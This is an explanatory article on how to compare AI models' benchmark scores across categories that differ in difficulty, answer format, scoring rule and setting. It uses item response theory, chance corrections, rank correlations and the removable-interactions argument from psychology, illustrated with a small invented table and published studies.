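# Comparing AI models on benchmarks whose task categories differ in setting and difficulty

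## What a table of benchmark scores contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare them. A single question or task, scored on its own, is an *item*. Every published score summarizes results from a large grid, with a row for each model, a column for each item and a mark in each cell for how the model did. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, calls this grid a "response matrix". People seldom print the grid because it is so large. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,257 items, the textbook's grid covers 48 models and has more than half a million cells. Researchers therefore sort the items into groups called *categories*, by subject or by kind of task, and publish one score per category for each model.

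Many papers say "dimension" instead. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026), for instance, divides its benchmark into six dimensions and gives an accuracy for each. The word can mislead, because in test theory a dimension is a separate underlying ability, and the items under one heading may not all draw on one ability. Scoring rules can also differ between headings. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), some dimensions have an accuracy, while others have an overlap score, which is the number of labels that the model and the human annotators both chose, divided by the number that either chose.

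A small invented table will serve as the example throughout:

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 50% |
| Model Y | 73% | 27% |

### Accuracy, chance and setting

Each figure in the table is an *accuracy*, the share of a category's items that the model answered correctly. A score of 88% describes only those items, but people usually draw broader conclusions from it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which concerns only the items in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the wider population of similar questions and is more uncertain. Inferring an underlying ability from the score is a larger step. *Validity*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions (86%) correctly and is then credited with "strong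 reasoning ability", a hidden property that should also show up in other wordings, other formats and real use. Adding more items would make the 86% more precise but wouldn't show that the questions measure reasoning.

The *chance score* is the accuracy that random guessing would give, which is 1/K with K options, or 25% with four. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks, reports that always choosing the first option scored 28%, and always choosing the second, third or fourth scored 27%, 23% and 22%, for an average of 25.0%. The weakest of the 22 models also scored 28%, which is above chance but no better than always choosing the first option. In *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, the number of options varies between items, so each item has its own chance score. In the table above, Y's 27% in category B would be close to chance if the items had four options,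 but well above it if they required a written answer.

The *setting* is the set of conditions under which a model answers: the format, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement, divides these conditions into three groups. "Task settings" cover how the items appear to the model and how it may solve them, "inference settings" cover choices such as how much reasoning effort it spends, and "scoring settings" cover how its answers are marked. The scoring rule also matters when a model makes repeated attempts. If an item counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the score can't be lower than the average of the five.

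Question format alone can change a model's score substantially. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) compares ordinary multiple choice with a version in which a group of questions shares one pool of answer options. On identical MMLU-Pro items, Google's Gemma 4 26B dropped from 72.5% to 51.8%, while the stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped only from 89.8% to 88.6%. An accuracy score therefore applies to a model in a particular setting, and changing the setting can affect some models more than others.

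### Three questions about one table

It is easy to slide between these questions without noticing:

- Is X better than Y at A?
- Is X better at A than at B?
- Is X's lead over Y larger in B than in A?

Each of these questions needs different evidence, although subtraction appears to answer them all. X is 15 points ahead of Y in A, X scores 38 points more in A than in B, and X's lead over Y is 23 points in B and 15 in A.

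Concluding that X is better than Y at A requires both models' answers to the same items in the same setting, and enough items that a 15-point gap is unlikely to be luck. Concluding that X is better at A than at B also requires knowing how hard A's items are compared with B's. X's two accuracies don't show this, since the whole 38-point difference could come from harder items in B. Concluding that X's lead is larger in B requires a justified unit for measuring leads, because a gap in percentage points can grow or shrink with the difficulty of the items even if neither model changes.

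### Ability and difficulty on one scale

"How good is the model?" and "how hard is the item?" have a standard joint treatment in item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school and admissions exams. It places models and items on one scale. A model's position is its *ability*, an item's position is its *difficulty*, and the difference between them sets the probability of a correct answer. The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

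P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's chance of getting an item right depends on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. When the difference is zero, the chance is 50%. The chance rises toward 100% as the difference increases and falls toward 0% as it decreases, but never reaches either.

Suppose X has an ability of 2 and every item in category A has a difficulty of 0. The difference is 2 and exp(−2) is about 0.135, so 1/(1 + 0.135) is about 0.88, which is X's 88% in the table.

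The formula is easier to handle as odds, meaning the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The odds are exp(ability − difficulty), so each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7. In category A, X's odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3, and Y's are 73 to 27, or about 2.7. The ratio of X's odds to Y's is also about 2.7, which puts X one unit above Y. The item's difficulty cancels out of this ratio, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* presents this cancellation as the reason the Rasch model can compare test-takers who have faced different items, provided the model fits the data. The scale's zero point is a convention, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. An ability of 2 is therefore not twice an ability of 1, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

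Analysts can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they estimate both together from the response matrix. When NIST did this with the answers of 22 models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Exam boards calibrate items on large samples of people, whereas AI researchers have tens or hundreds of distinct models, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the resulting item estimates can be much less precise. Asking the same model again reduces noise but doesn't increase the number of distinct models in the sample.

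Someone who has only category scores can still apply the formula by treating each category as a single item, as in the worked example above for category A. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) does the same for whole benchmarks, giving each model one ability and each benchmark one difficulty. This method is a simplification because real categories mix easy and hard items, which makes accuracy rise more gradually with ability than the formula implies.

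### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. *Discrimination* is the name for that sharpness, in an item or in a whole category, and a common extension gives each item its own value:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

If one model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty and another's is one unit below, their chances of answering correctly are 73% and 27% when the item's discrimination is 1. With a discrimination of 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so a single answer is good evidence of which model gave it. With a discrimination of 0.3, they are 57% and 43%, so an answer does little to distinguish the models.

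A spread of that size is realistic. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the theory to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer, and finds that discriminations vary roughly tenfold within each one. Statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight.

Another extension allows for guessing. On a four-option item even a hopeless model is right about a quarter of the time, so the curve should level off near 25% instead of falling to zero:

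P(correct) = guess + (1 − guess) × (the previous formula)

With a guessing value of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1, X's chance of correctly answering an item whose difficulty is two units below its ability rises from 88% to 91%. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance instead of 50%.

The fuller formulas describe the data better, but their extra quantities are harder to estimate reliably. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three versions to the answers of 102 language models to 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. They then measured how consistently each quantity ranked the items across languages, on a scale from about 0 (chance) to 1 (identical order). The score was 0.54 for difficulty under the Rasch model and 0.19 for discrimination in the version that adds only discrimination. The Rasch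 model is therefore a reasonable place to start even though it is wrong in detail, particularly for someone with a table of four percentages, which is too little data to estimate discrimination and guessing separately.

### Rank agreement

Without a fitted model of this kind, accuracy can only rank AI models by ability, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. It can show that X is ahead of Y, but not by how much. Rankings from two benchmarks, or two categories, can still be compared. *Rank agreement* is the extent to which they put the same models in the same order.

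The example can be extended with two more models, V and W. V scores 70% in A and 31% in B, and W scores 55% and 15%. The models rank X, Y, V, W in A and X, V, Y, W in B. Five of the six pairs of models are in the same order in both categories; only Y and V swap. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so here tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) converts tau to the share of pairs in the wrong order with the formula (1 − tau)/2, which here gives one pair in six.

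Spearman's rho uses the ranks themselves. Y and V each move by one place, which gives a rho of 0.8. Both measures equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, but they differ in between, so a rho of 0.8 in one paper and a tau of 0.67 in another may describe the same disagreement.

Neither measure depends on the size of the gaps between models or on the overall level of the scores. Y and V are 3 points apart in A and 4 points apart in B, but their swap lowers tau as much as a swap between neighbours 30 points apart would. If every model lost another 10 points in B, the rank agreement would be unchanged, so even a tau of 1 is no evidence that two categories are equally hard.

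### How models came to have so many scores

Developers first train a language model on a very large and varied body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The resulting model is a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or to prepare it for a specific task.

According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, benchmarks for language understanding once typically came with a training set, and researchers trained or fine-tuned a model on it before testing the model on unseen items of the same kind. Later, researchers increasingly prompted a general-purpose model with the task, often including a few solved examples, so they could test one model on dozens of benchmarks. Benchmarks grew accordingly, from single datasets such as SQuAD (2016) to small collections such as SuperGLUE (2019) and then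 to very large ones such as BIG-bench (2022).

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) picked 16 core test scenarios for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) and found that earlier work had tested each model on only 17.9% of them, on average. Some prominent models had no scenario in common. Even scores on the same dataset often came from different settings. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, some published figures came from fine-tuned models and others from prompted ones. Changing only the details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models with the same prompting method and raised the coverage of the core scenarios to 96.0%. Suites like HELM helped make it normal to report a row of scores for a model instead of a single number.

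Reporting scores on many benchmarks has proved easier than keeping the test conditions uniform. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gathers publicly available results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, sorted into categories, and only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. Some of the benchmarks report the percentage of questions answered correctly, while others report the percentage of tasks solved. A comparison table built from public results is likely to have neighbouring columns that come from quite different settings.

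## Why the same percentage means different things in different categories

Suppose X has an ability of 1 and Y an ability of 0, in both categories. (X and category A both sit one unit lower than in the earlier calculation, which changes nothing.) Let every item in category A have a difficulty of −1 and every item in category B a difficulty of +1. The Rasch formula then gives:

| | Ability minus difficulty in A | Accuracy in A | Ability minus difficulty in B | Accuracy in B |
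|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| Model Y | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |

These are the four percentages in the invented table. Each model has the same ability in A and B, so X's 38-point drop comes entirely from harder items. X's lead over Y is one unit of ability in both categories, although it is 15 percentage points in one and 23 in the other.

The formula would give the same four numbers in the table if the items in both categories had difficulty −1 and both models were two units less able in B, because it uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. We therefore cannot tell from a drop that every model shares whether the items are harder or the models are all worse at that kind of task.

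Besides difficulty, a percentage depends on the number of answer options, the scoring rule, the working conditions and mistakes in the answer key. A real table usually reflects several of these factors.

### Harder items

A model's score can drop sharply as tasks get harder, even within a single benchmark. *WebForge* (2026), which tests AI models on tasks in a web browser, rates its tasks on seven kinds of difficulty, each with three levels. Google's Gemini-3-Pro completed 90.8% of the tasks at the lowest level of visual complexity and 55.8% at the highest. Tasks that are hard in one way tend to be hard in others, so visual complexity probably doesn't account for the whole 35-point gap. If these two groups of tasks were labeled "shopping" and "travel" instead of "simple pages" and "complex pages", many readers would mistake the difference in difficulty for a weakness at travel tasks.

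Comparing many models helps show whether a low score reflects a hard category or one model's weakness. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) put AI models into small teams where a scripted teammate causes trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut, and checked whether the model under test still reached the right outcome. Of their 240 tasks, 94 come from real-world records such as accident reports and clinical cases, and 146 are adapted from existing benchmarks. Each model is scored only on tasks it can solve alone when given all the facts, which removes most failures caused by being unable to solve the task itself. The researchers ranked 25 configurations of 19 models, since some models ran at two levels of reasoning effort.

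Models scored 10.7 points lower on average on the benchmark-built tasks than on the real-world ones (interval 6.4 to 14.7), but the two sets of scores ranked the models almost identically. Their correlation, r, was 0.99, where 1 would mean that all 25 points lie on one rising straight line. Kendall's tau was 0.92, which means that about 4% of pairs of models are in a different order in the two sets. Comparing the models shows that the real-world scores are higher because those tasks are easier. With only one model's scores, a reader could mistake the difference for a talent for real-world cases. The label "real-world" is at best a rough guide to what makes the tasks easier, because difficulty also varied within each group. Among the benchmark-built tasks, for example, negotiations and team decisions were the hardest.

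### Answer options and chance

So far, the questions in category B have had no answer options. If each had four options and the models guessed whenever they couldn't answer, then by the guessing formula X's accuracy would rise from 50% to 62.5% and Y's from 27% to 45%, even though neither model's ability had changed.

The standard correction puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

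For X this gives (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 50%, and for Y it gives 27%, so in this idealized case the correction exactly removes the effect of guessing. *MuseBench* applies the correction to each item. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer loses a third of a point with four options and a full point with two.

The correction does not adjust for difficulty, so X still has 88% in A and 50% in B. It also assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options, which is often false. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice items. A method that used which wrong option a model prefers predicted unseen answers better than methods that used only whether answers were right or wrong. Balepur and colleagues found in 2024 that models generally beat chance even when they see the options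 without the question, as *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) recounts. Some models also habitually give the same answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the very small Qwen3:0.6B nearly always answered yes. On affirmative statements it got 99.7% of the valid inferences right but only 3.0% of the invalid ones, a gap that its overall accuracy of 54.8% does not show.

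Answer options also help a model that isn't guessing blindly, because it can rule some of them out. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six chatbots' answers to the same 150 questions with five options and with none. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without. Correcting 86.9% for a chance score of 20% gives 83.6%, which removes only about 3 points of the 16-point gap.

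A high chance score also doesn't make a category easy. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a test on a project-management method, models averaged about 94% on single-answer multiple choice and 87.5% on true/false questions, where random guessing would get 50%. Correcting for chance lowers the true/false figure to 75%, which widens the gap. Each format had its own 32 questions, so the true/false ones may simply have been harder.

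The number of options does not fully explain the difference in scores between the two tasks in *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), although it appears to. SHELF is a collection of 62,899 machine-written documents with library catalogue labels. Each document has one of 21 subjects and one of 133 genres, so both tasks use the same texts. Bommarito tested 25 configurations, mostly text encoders, which turn a document into a list of numbers from which a simple classifier learns to predict the label. The score was macro-F1, an average over labels that penalizes both missing a label and using it wrongly.

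The mean score fell from 0.82 on subjects to 0.17 on genres, and every configuration lost at least about 0.6. Blind guessing would score about 0.05 on the 21 subject labels and under 0.01 on the 133 genre labels, so chance explains perhaps 0.04 of the 0.65 drop. Register (the tone of the writing) has only 8 labels, so guessing would score highest there, but the best score was 0.64, against 0.89 for subjects. Presumably the labels in some sets are harder to tell apart, regardless of how many there are.

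The models mostly kept their order even though their scores fell. Across the 24 distinct models, the rank correlation between subjects and genres was 0.815, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.94. An early analysis of nine models gave only 0.45, so even an estimate this rough requires a fair number of models.

When a category has no answer options to count, running a random guesser is a practical way to find its chance score. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten psychology experiments that AI models complete in a web browser. Each session is scored from 0 to 100, and on most tasks 15% of the score is for finishing, 35% for accuracy and 50% for showing human patterns of behaviour. A script that presses random valid keys went through every experiment ten times under the same scoring. Its average ranged from 23.9 on a memory task to 40.9 on a pair of repeated games.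 A score of 35 is therefore about 11 points above random play on the memory task and about 6 points below it on the games.

All four models in the main comparison averaged less than the random script on a foraging game, in which the player decides whether to keep harvesting a patch with shrinking yields or travel to a new one. The script averaged 32.6 and the models between 24.9 and 30.2. The models almost never left a patch, so they made the best decision less often than random key presses did. The script also always finished, which earned it 15 points. Scores varied a lot between sessions, so the best of the four may not be worse than random. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 77.7 in its single session, which suggests that the game is playable and that these four inexpensive models shared a bad strategy.

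### Scoring rules

Take an item with three correct labels, and a model that gives two of them plus one wrong one. Under exact match it scores 0. Under the overlap score from the previous section it scores 2/4, or 50%. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that it gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

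Both are 2/3 here, so F1 is 67%. One answer has earned 0%, 50% and 67%.

Scoring rules that require several things at once are especially strict. A model that passes each of five independent checks 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. *PotARCin* (2026) applies such a rule to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a pattern from example grids and produces a new grid. It counts a puzzle as solved only if the model produces the correct grid and also passes five further tests of the same skill. Accuracy was 25 to 52 points lower under this rule than when only the output grid was checked.

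The same written answers can receive very different scores under different grading methods, and a results table could report any of those scores for the category. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on cardiology tasks and graded most answers in two ways. For emergency management, the answers averaged 86.80 out of 100 for overall clinical quality but contained only 34.75% of the key points that cardiologists had listed in advance. Li and colleagues think that models often propose a sensible plan but leave out time-critical details.

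The software that applies a rule can also fail. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks. In one problem about the tension in a rope, a model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model zero.

### Working conditions

Tool access is the easiest difference to overlook. In the physics study, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 had tools on three of the six benchmarks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none on any of them. GPT-5.6-Sol's row therefore mixes scores obtained with tools and scores obtained without them.

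A task can also change when the model has to work with a teammate. In the negotiation tasks of Wu and colleagues, the goal is to divide resources so that the two sides' combined value is as high as possible. The leading models found the best split in 100% of runs when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, in 84% with an ordinary teammate, and in 14% with a teammate who pushed for a worse split and threatened to walk away. The scoring rule matters too, because the deals they gave in to still averaged 95% of the highest possible combined value.

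Scores also depend on what input the model receives. In one CogArena task, the model must say which way a cloud of moving dots is drifting. The models received one screenshot per step, and a single still image contains no motion. Three of the four scored below the random script, but this is very little evidence about their ability to judge motion. Fernandez and colleagues also reran four tasks with page text only. Scores fell by 31% to 53% relative to the original scores. They fell by 49% even on a task about spotting fraudulent emails, where the models still had the full text of the emails. The researchers suspect that the models had used the screenshots mainly to find their way around the page.

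### Faulty items

Some items have a wrong answer key, or a question with no single right answer. The formulas so far assume that a strong enough model gets everything right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version that drops this assumption and gives each item a ceiling:

P(correct) = guess + (ceiling − guess) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

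An item's ceiling is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model gives the answer in the key. A sound item with high difficulty has a ceiling near 1, so the strongest models start to get it right. On an item with a wrong key, more ability doesn't help and often hurts, because stronger models are more likely to give the true answer. Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to find mistakes in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, according to a consensus of strong models.

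If 10% of a category's items have wrong answer keys and no model matches them, the highest possible score is 90%, and a model that would otherwise score 88% scores 79%. The share of faulty items varies widely between categories. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric language model, describes an audit of 15 benchmark sets that removed 0.6% of the items in one set and 18.2% in another. A score of 90% leaves plenty of room for improvement on the first set, but before the audit a model could reach 90% on the second only by matching many of the faulty answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) covers Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been wrong.

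The same faulty answer key lowers measured accuracy more when a question has no options to choose from. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares computed answers with multiple choice on identical problems. Removing the defective keys raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points for computed answers but by only 2 to 6 points for multiple choice. When a model's result isn't among the options, the model often picks the nearest one, which may be the wrong answer that the key marks as correct.

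Faulty questions, reference answers and grading can create an entire difference between categories. Before the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83.0% on UGPhysics and 13.0% on PRISM-Physics, without tools on either. After the physicists dropped the faulty questions and Ansari and colleagues regraded the rest with one common method, the scores were 92.1% and 94.6%. The original scores could easily have been misread as showing that the model can do undergraduate exercises but not advanced problems. Dropping 26 of the 100 PRISM-Physics questions may have raised the second score, but the model would still have scored 70% if it had failed all 26. Across the six benchmarks, the physicists attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the questions or reference answers, 95 to the graders and 19 to the model.

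### When every model scores low

CardioBench has 13 tasks, and the seven models did worst on two of them, averaging 17.25 on reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and 17.34 on clinical ethics. These similar scores mean different things because guessing would earn a different score on each task. The ECG task asks for a written interpretation, so a blind guesser would probably score close to zero, and the models must have got something right. The ethics task has five options, so a guesser would average 20%. Guessing on its 215 questions would usually score between about 15% and 25%, so the models' scores of 15.35% to 20.47% are consistent with guessing.

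Li and colleagues list the possible reasons for the ethics result: difficult scenarios, ambiguous options, a wrong answer key or a mix-up in the order of the options, software that misread the answers, or bad reasoning by all seven models. They say the aggregate results aren't enough to tell which of these is responsible. Elsewhere, though, they take the low scores as a sign that the models share a difficulty with ethical reasoning, which is more than the scores support. The same models did well on several other written clinical tasks, so the answer key seems like the first thing to check.

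There is more evidence about why the ECG score is low. The two grading methods agree to within 2 points, so the choice between them doesn't explain it. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison in which general-purpose models did substantially worse than a dedicated ECG system. If another system can read such tracings, the low score more likely reflects a weakness that general-purpose models share. None of this evidence comes from the category averages. For the ethics task, Li and colleagues call for an expert audit of every item, a check of the answer key and a formal comparison with chance before anyone draws strong conclusions about the models.

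## How to judge whether a model is especially weak in one category

A model is especially weak in a category if it is further behind in ability there than in other categories. Y is worse than X in category B, but it is not especially weak there. Although X leads by 15 points in category A and by 23 in category B, the previous section showed that the gap in ability is the same in both (X has ability 1 and Y has ability 0).

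If we add a category C whose items are all very easy, with a difficulty of −3, X scores 98% there and Y 95%, so the lead shrinks to 3 points. The lead would also be 3 points in a very hard category with a difficulty of 4, where X would score 5% and Y 2%. Under the Rasch formula, a one-unit gap in ability never produces a lead above 24.5 points, and the lead comes close to that only when the items' difficulty is between or near the two models' abilities.

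### The choice of unit

Percentage points are only one way to measure a lead. The ratios below come from the unrounded accuracies:

| | Category C | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| Model Y | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| X's lead in points | 3 | 15 | 23 |
| Y's errors for each error by X | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| X's odds divided by Y's | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Y looks weakest at B if we compare the models in points. If we compare their errors, Y looks weakest at C, and B is its best category. If we compare their odds, Y is equally far behind in all three categories.

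In psychology too, the choice of scale can change which group shows the larger effect. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, simulates a company that tests whether mentoring stops employees from quitting. Mentoring cuts the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. It seems to work better on site when the reductions are measured in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but better remotely when they are measured as a share of the original risk (76% against 30%). The effect is also larger for remote workers on the log-odds scale, which the Rasch formula uses for ability.

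Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points. Similarly, someone with 1,000 tasks like those in B should care that Y would fail about 230 more of them than X. That is a good reason to give the work to X, but it isn't evidence that Y is especially weak at B, since Y would fall just as far behind on any other tasks of that difficulty.

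Testing the models on more items doesn't help, because it only makes the 15 and the 23 more precise. Statisticians call a pattern like this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor (which model) depends on another (which category). *Ubiquitous bias and false discovery due to model misspecification* reports "catastrophic" rates of false discovery when researchers use ordinary linear models to look for interactions in yes-or-no outcomes. Right and wrong answers to benchmark items are yes-or-no outcomes.

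The choice of unit also affects attempts to separate general from specific weaknesses. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) splits the variation in open vision-language models' accuracies across 11 visual categories into the difficulty of each category, the overall level of each model and a remainder. Luck alone would produce a remainder of about 1.6 points, and the paper concludes that most of the remainder reflects real differences between models. That may well be true, but a split in percentage points leaves a remainder even when no model has a specific weakness. The same method applied to the table above puts Y about 5 points below expectation in B and about 5 points above it in C, although Y is one unit behind X in both.

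### Equal gains on one benchmark

Gains over time raise the same problem as leads between models. Suppose that every item in a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and that each new version of a model is one unit more able than the last. If the first version has an ability of 0, the first five versions score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, so progress would appear to be slowing on a plot of the scores, even though ability rose by the same amount each time.

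A real benchmark has items at many difficulties, and how much a model's score rises when the model improves depends on how many items lie in the range of difficulty where it is improving. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of items along a difficulty scale, with each item weighted equally. If most items are easy, two models can get nearly the same score while being far apart on the harder questions that a user cares about. If few or no items fall in some range of difficulty, a model can improve a lot in that range while its score barely rises. The paper analyses 25 popular benchmarks from seven domains and finds that both problems are widespread.

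Sudden jumps in score are just as ambiguous. On a benchmark of 300 items, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more correct answers. The model may have improved broadly, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar items require.

Researchers have run into this problem with schoolchildren's test scores. According to several reports, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils grows fastest over the summer break. Rohrer and Arslan cite a 2019 analysis by von Hippel and Hamrock, who found that conclusions about growing gaps can depend on whether researchers count correct answers or estimate ability with item response theory.

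An ability scale doesn't entirely remove the problem, because "equal steps" means equal on the Rasch scale. If someone stretched one end of that scale and adjusted the formula to compensate, the steps would no longer be equal, but the formula would predict exactly the same answers. A claim about equal progress therefore needs a reason for the choice of unit as well as a formula that fits the data.

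### What survives when the scale is unknown

Suppose we know nothing about how ability turns into accuracy, except that within each category more ability gives a higher expected score. Call the unknown increasing functions f_A and f_B:

score in A = f_A(ability at A)

score in B = f_B(ability at B)

The two functions absorb everything that differs between the categories, including difficulty, discrimination, guessing and the scoring rule.

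Models can still be ranked by score within each category, because scores there increase with ability. X is therefore better than Y at A, where it scores 88% and Y scores 73%, and at B, where it also scores higher.

X's scores of 88% and 50% can't be meaningfully compared with each other, because the first depends on f_A and the second on f_B, a different unknown function.

Comparing the leads doesn't work either. The function relating ability to score in each category only has to increase, so it could be steep or shallow between the two models' positions. A 15-point lead in A and a 23-point lead in B could therefore come from any two positive gaps in ability, and the larger gap could be in A.

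No choice of increasing functions can undo a *reversal*, in which each of two models is ahead in one category. Model V, from the extended example in the first section, is 3 points behind Y in A and 4 points ahead of it in B. Unless these differences are due to luck, Y must be more able than V at A and less able at B, which a single general ability cannot produce. These small differences are therefore evidence that Y and V have different strengths. X's much larger leads over Y are not evidence that X and Y do.

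### Removable interactions

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made this argument about memory research in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). He imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall falls over time in both conditions, but further in the second. A researcher would naturally conclude that people forget faster in the second condition.

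Loftus then drew four increasing curves that could link the quality of the stored information to the probability of recall. For the same recall scores, the conclusion holds under two of the curves. Under the third, information fades equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth it fades faster in the first condition.

Some patterns without a crossing can be interpreted if we know that the curve flattens, so that each improvement in quality adds less to recall than the one before. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, like the Rasch formula's, doesn't help unless we also know its exact form, because an S-shaped curve bends one way at low scores and the other way at high ones.

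Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction *removable* if it disappears under some change of scale that preserves the order of the values. They borrow an example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal depends on whether they are measured in speed or in time saved, and both measures are valid.

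Wagenmakers and colleagues also checked how often published interactions are of the safer, nonremovable kind. They classified, partly by eye, the 66 significant two-by-two interactions they found in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*. Only four were nonremovable, 20 were removable, and 42 were borderline cases, in which two groups or conditions appear to tie in one place and differ in another.

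An interaction is nonremovable if two models tie exactly in one category and differ in another, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish a tie. It is especially weak evidence of a tie when scores are near chance or near the maximum, where small differences are hard to detect. Benchmark tables often contain such scores. For example, if two models both score 98% in an easy category but 60% and 45% in a hard one, the 98% scores are poor evidence that the models are equally good at the easy tasks.

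For decades, researchers had no statistical procedure for deciding whether an interaction was removable by a change of scale. Dunn and Anderson (2024) provide one in *The monotonic linear model*. The procedure also assesses how far an interaction is from being removable.

These results need an adjustment before they apply to benchmark categories, because Loftus assumes that the same curve links ability to score in every cell of the table. Suppose X scores 80% in one category and 60% in another, while Y scores 40% and 50%. X does better in the first category than in the second, while Y does the reverse, so with a single curve the interaction would be nonremovable. But X is ahead of Y in both categories, and if each category has its own curve, abilities of 1 for X and 0 for Y can produce all four scores. The curves would have a discrimination of 1.79 and a difficulty of 0.23 in the first category,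 and 0.41 and 0 in the second. When categories have separate curves, an interaction is nonremovable only if the order of the models changes between categories.

Loftus also describes a test called double cancellation, which can find a nonremovable interaction even without a crossing if the table has at least three rows and three columns. The test compares scores in different columns, so it can't be used for categories with separate curves either.

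### When one task discriminates better

Clinical psychologists have faced a related problem in schizophrenia research. According to *Windows to the soul*, a 2013 review of vision research on the condition, patients do worse than healthy people on practically every task. A researcher who finds a large deficit on a memory test must therefore show that it isn't just the general deficit showing up strongly because the test is sensitive.

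A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between test-takers rather than luck. If one of two tests is more reliable, less able people will fall further behind on it, even if they have no specific deficit. In 1973 Chapman and Chapman argued that this problem made most of the several dozen studies of specific deficits published each year hard to interpret.

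The effect can be large. Suppose the items in two categories all have a difficulty of 0.5, halfway between the abilities of X and Y. With a discrimination of 3, X scores 82% and Y 18%. With a discrimination of 0.3, X scores 54% and Y 46%. X's lead is about 64 points in one category and about 7 in the other, although the models' abilities are the same in both. The two scores average 50% in each category, so you can't detect this difference from the averages. Ambiguous questions or careless marking could produce a difference of this kind.

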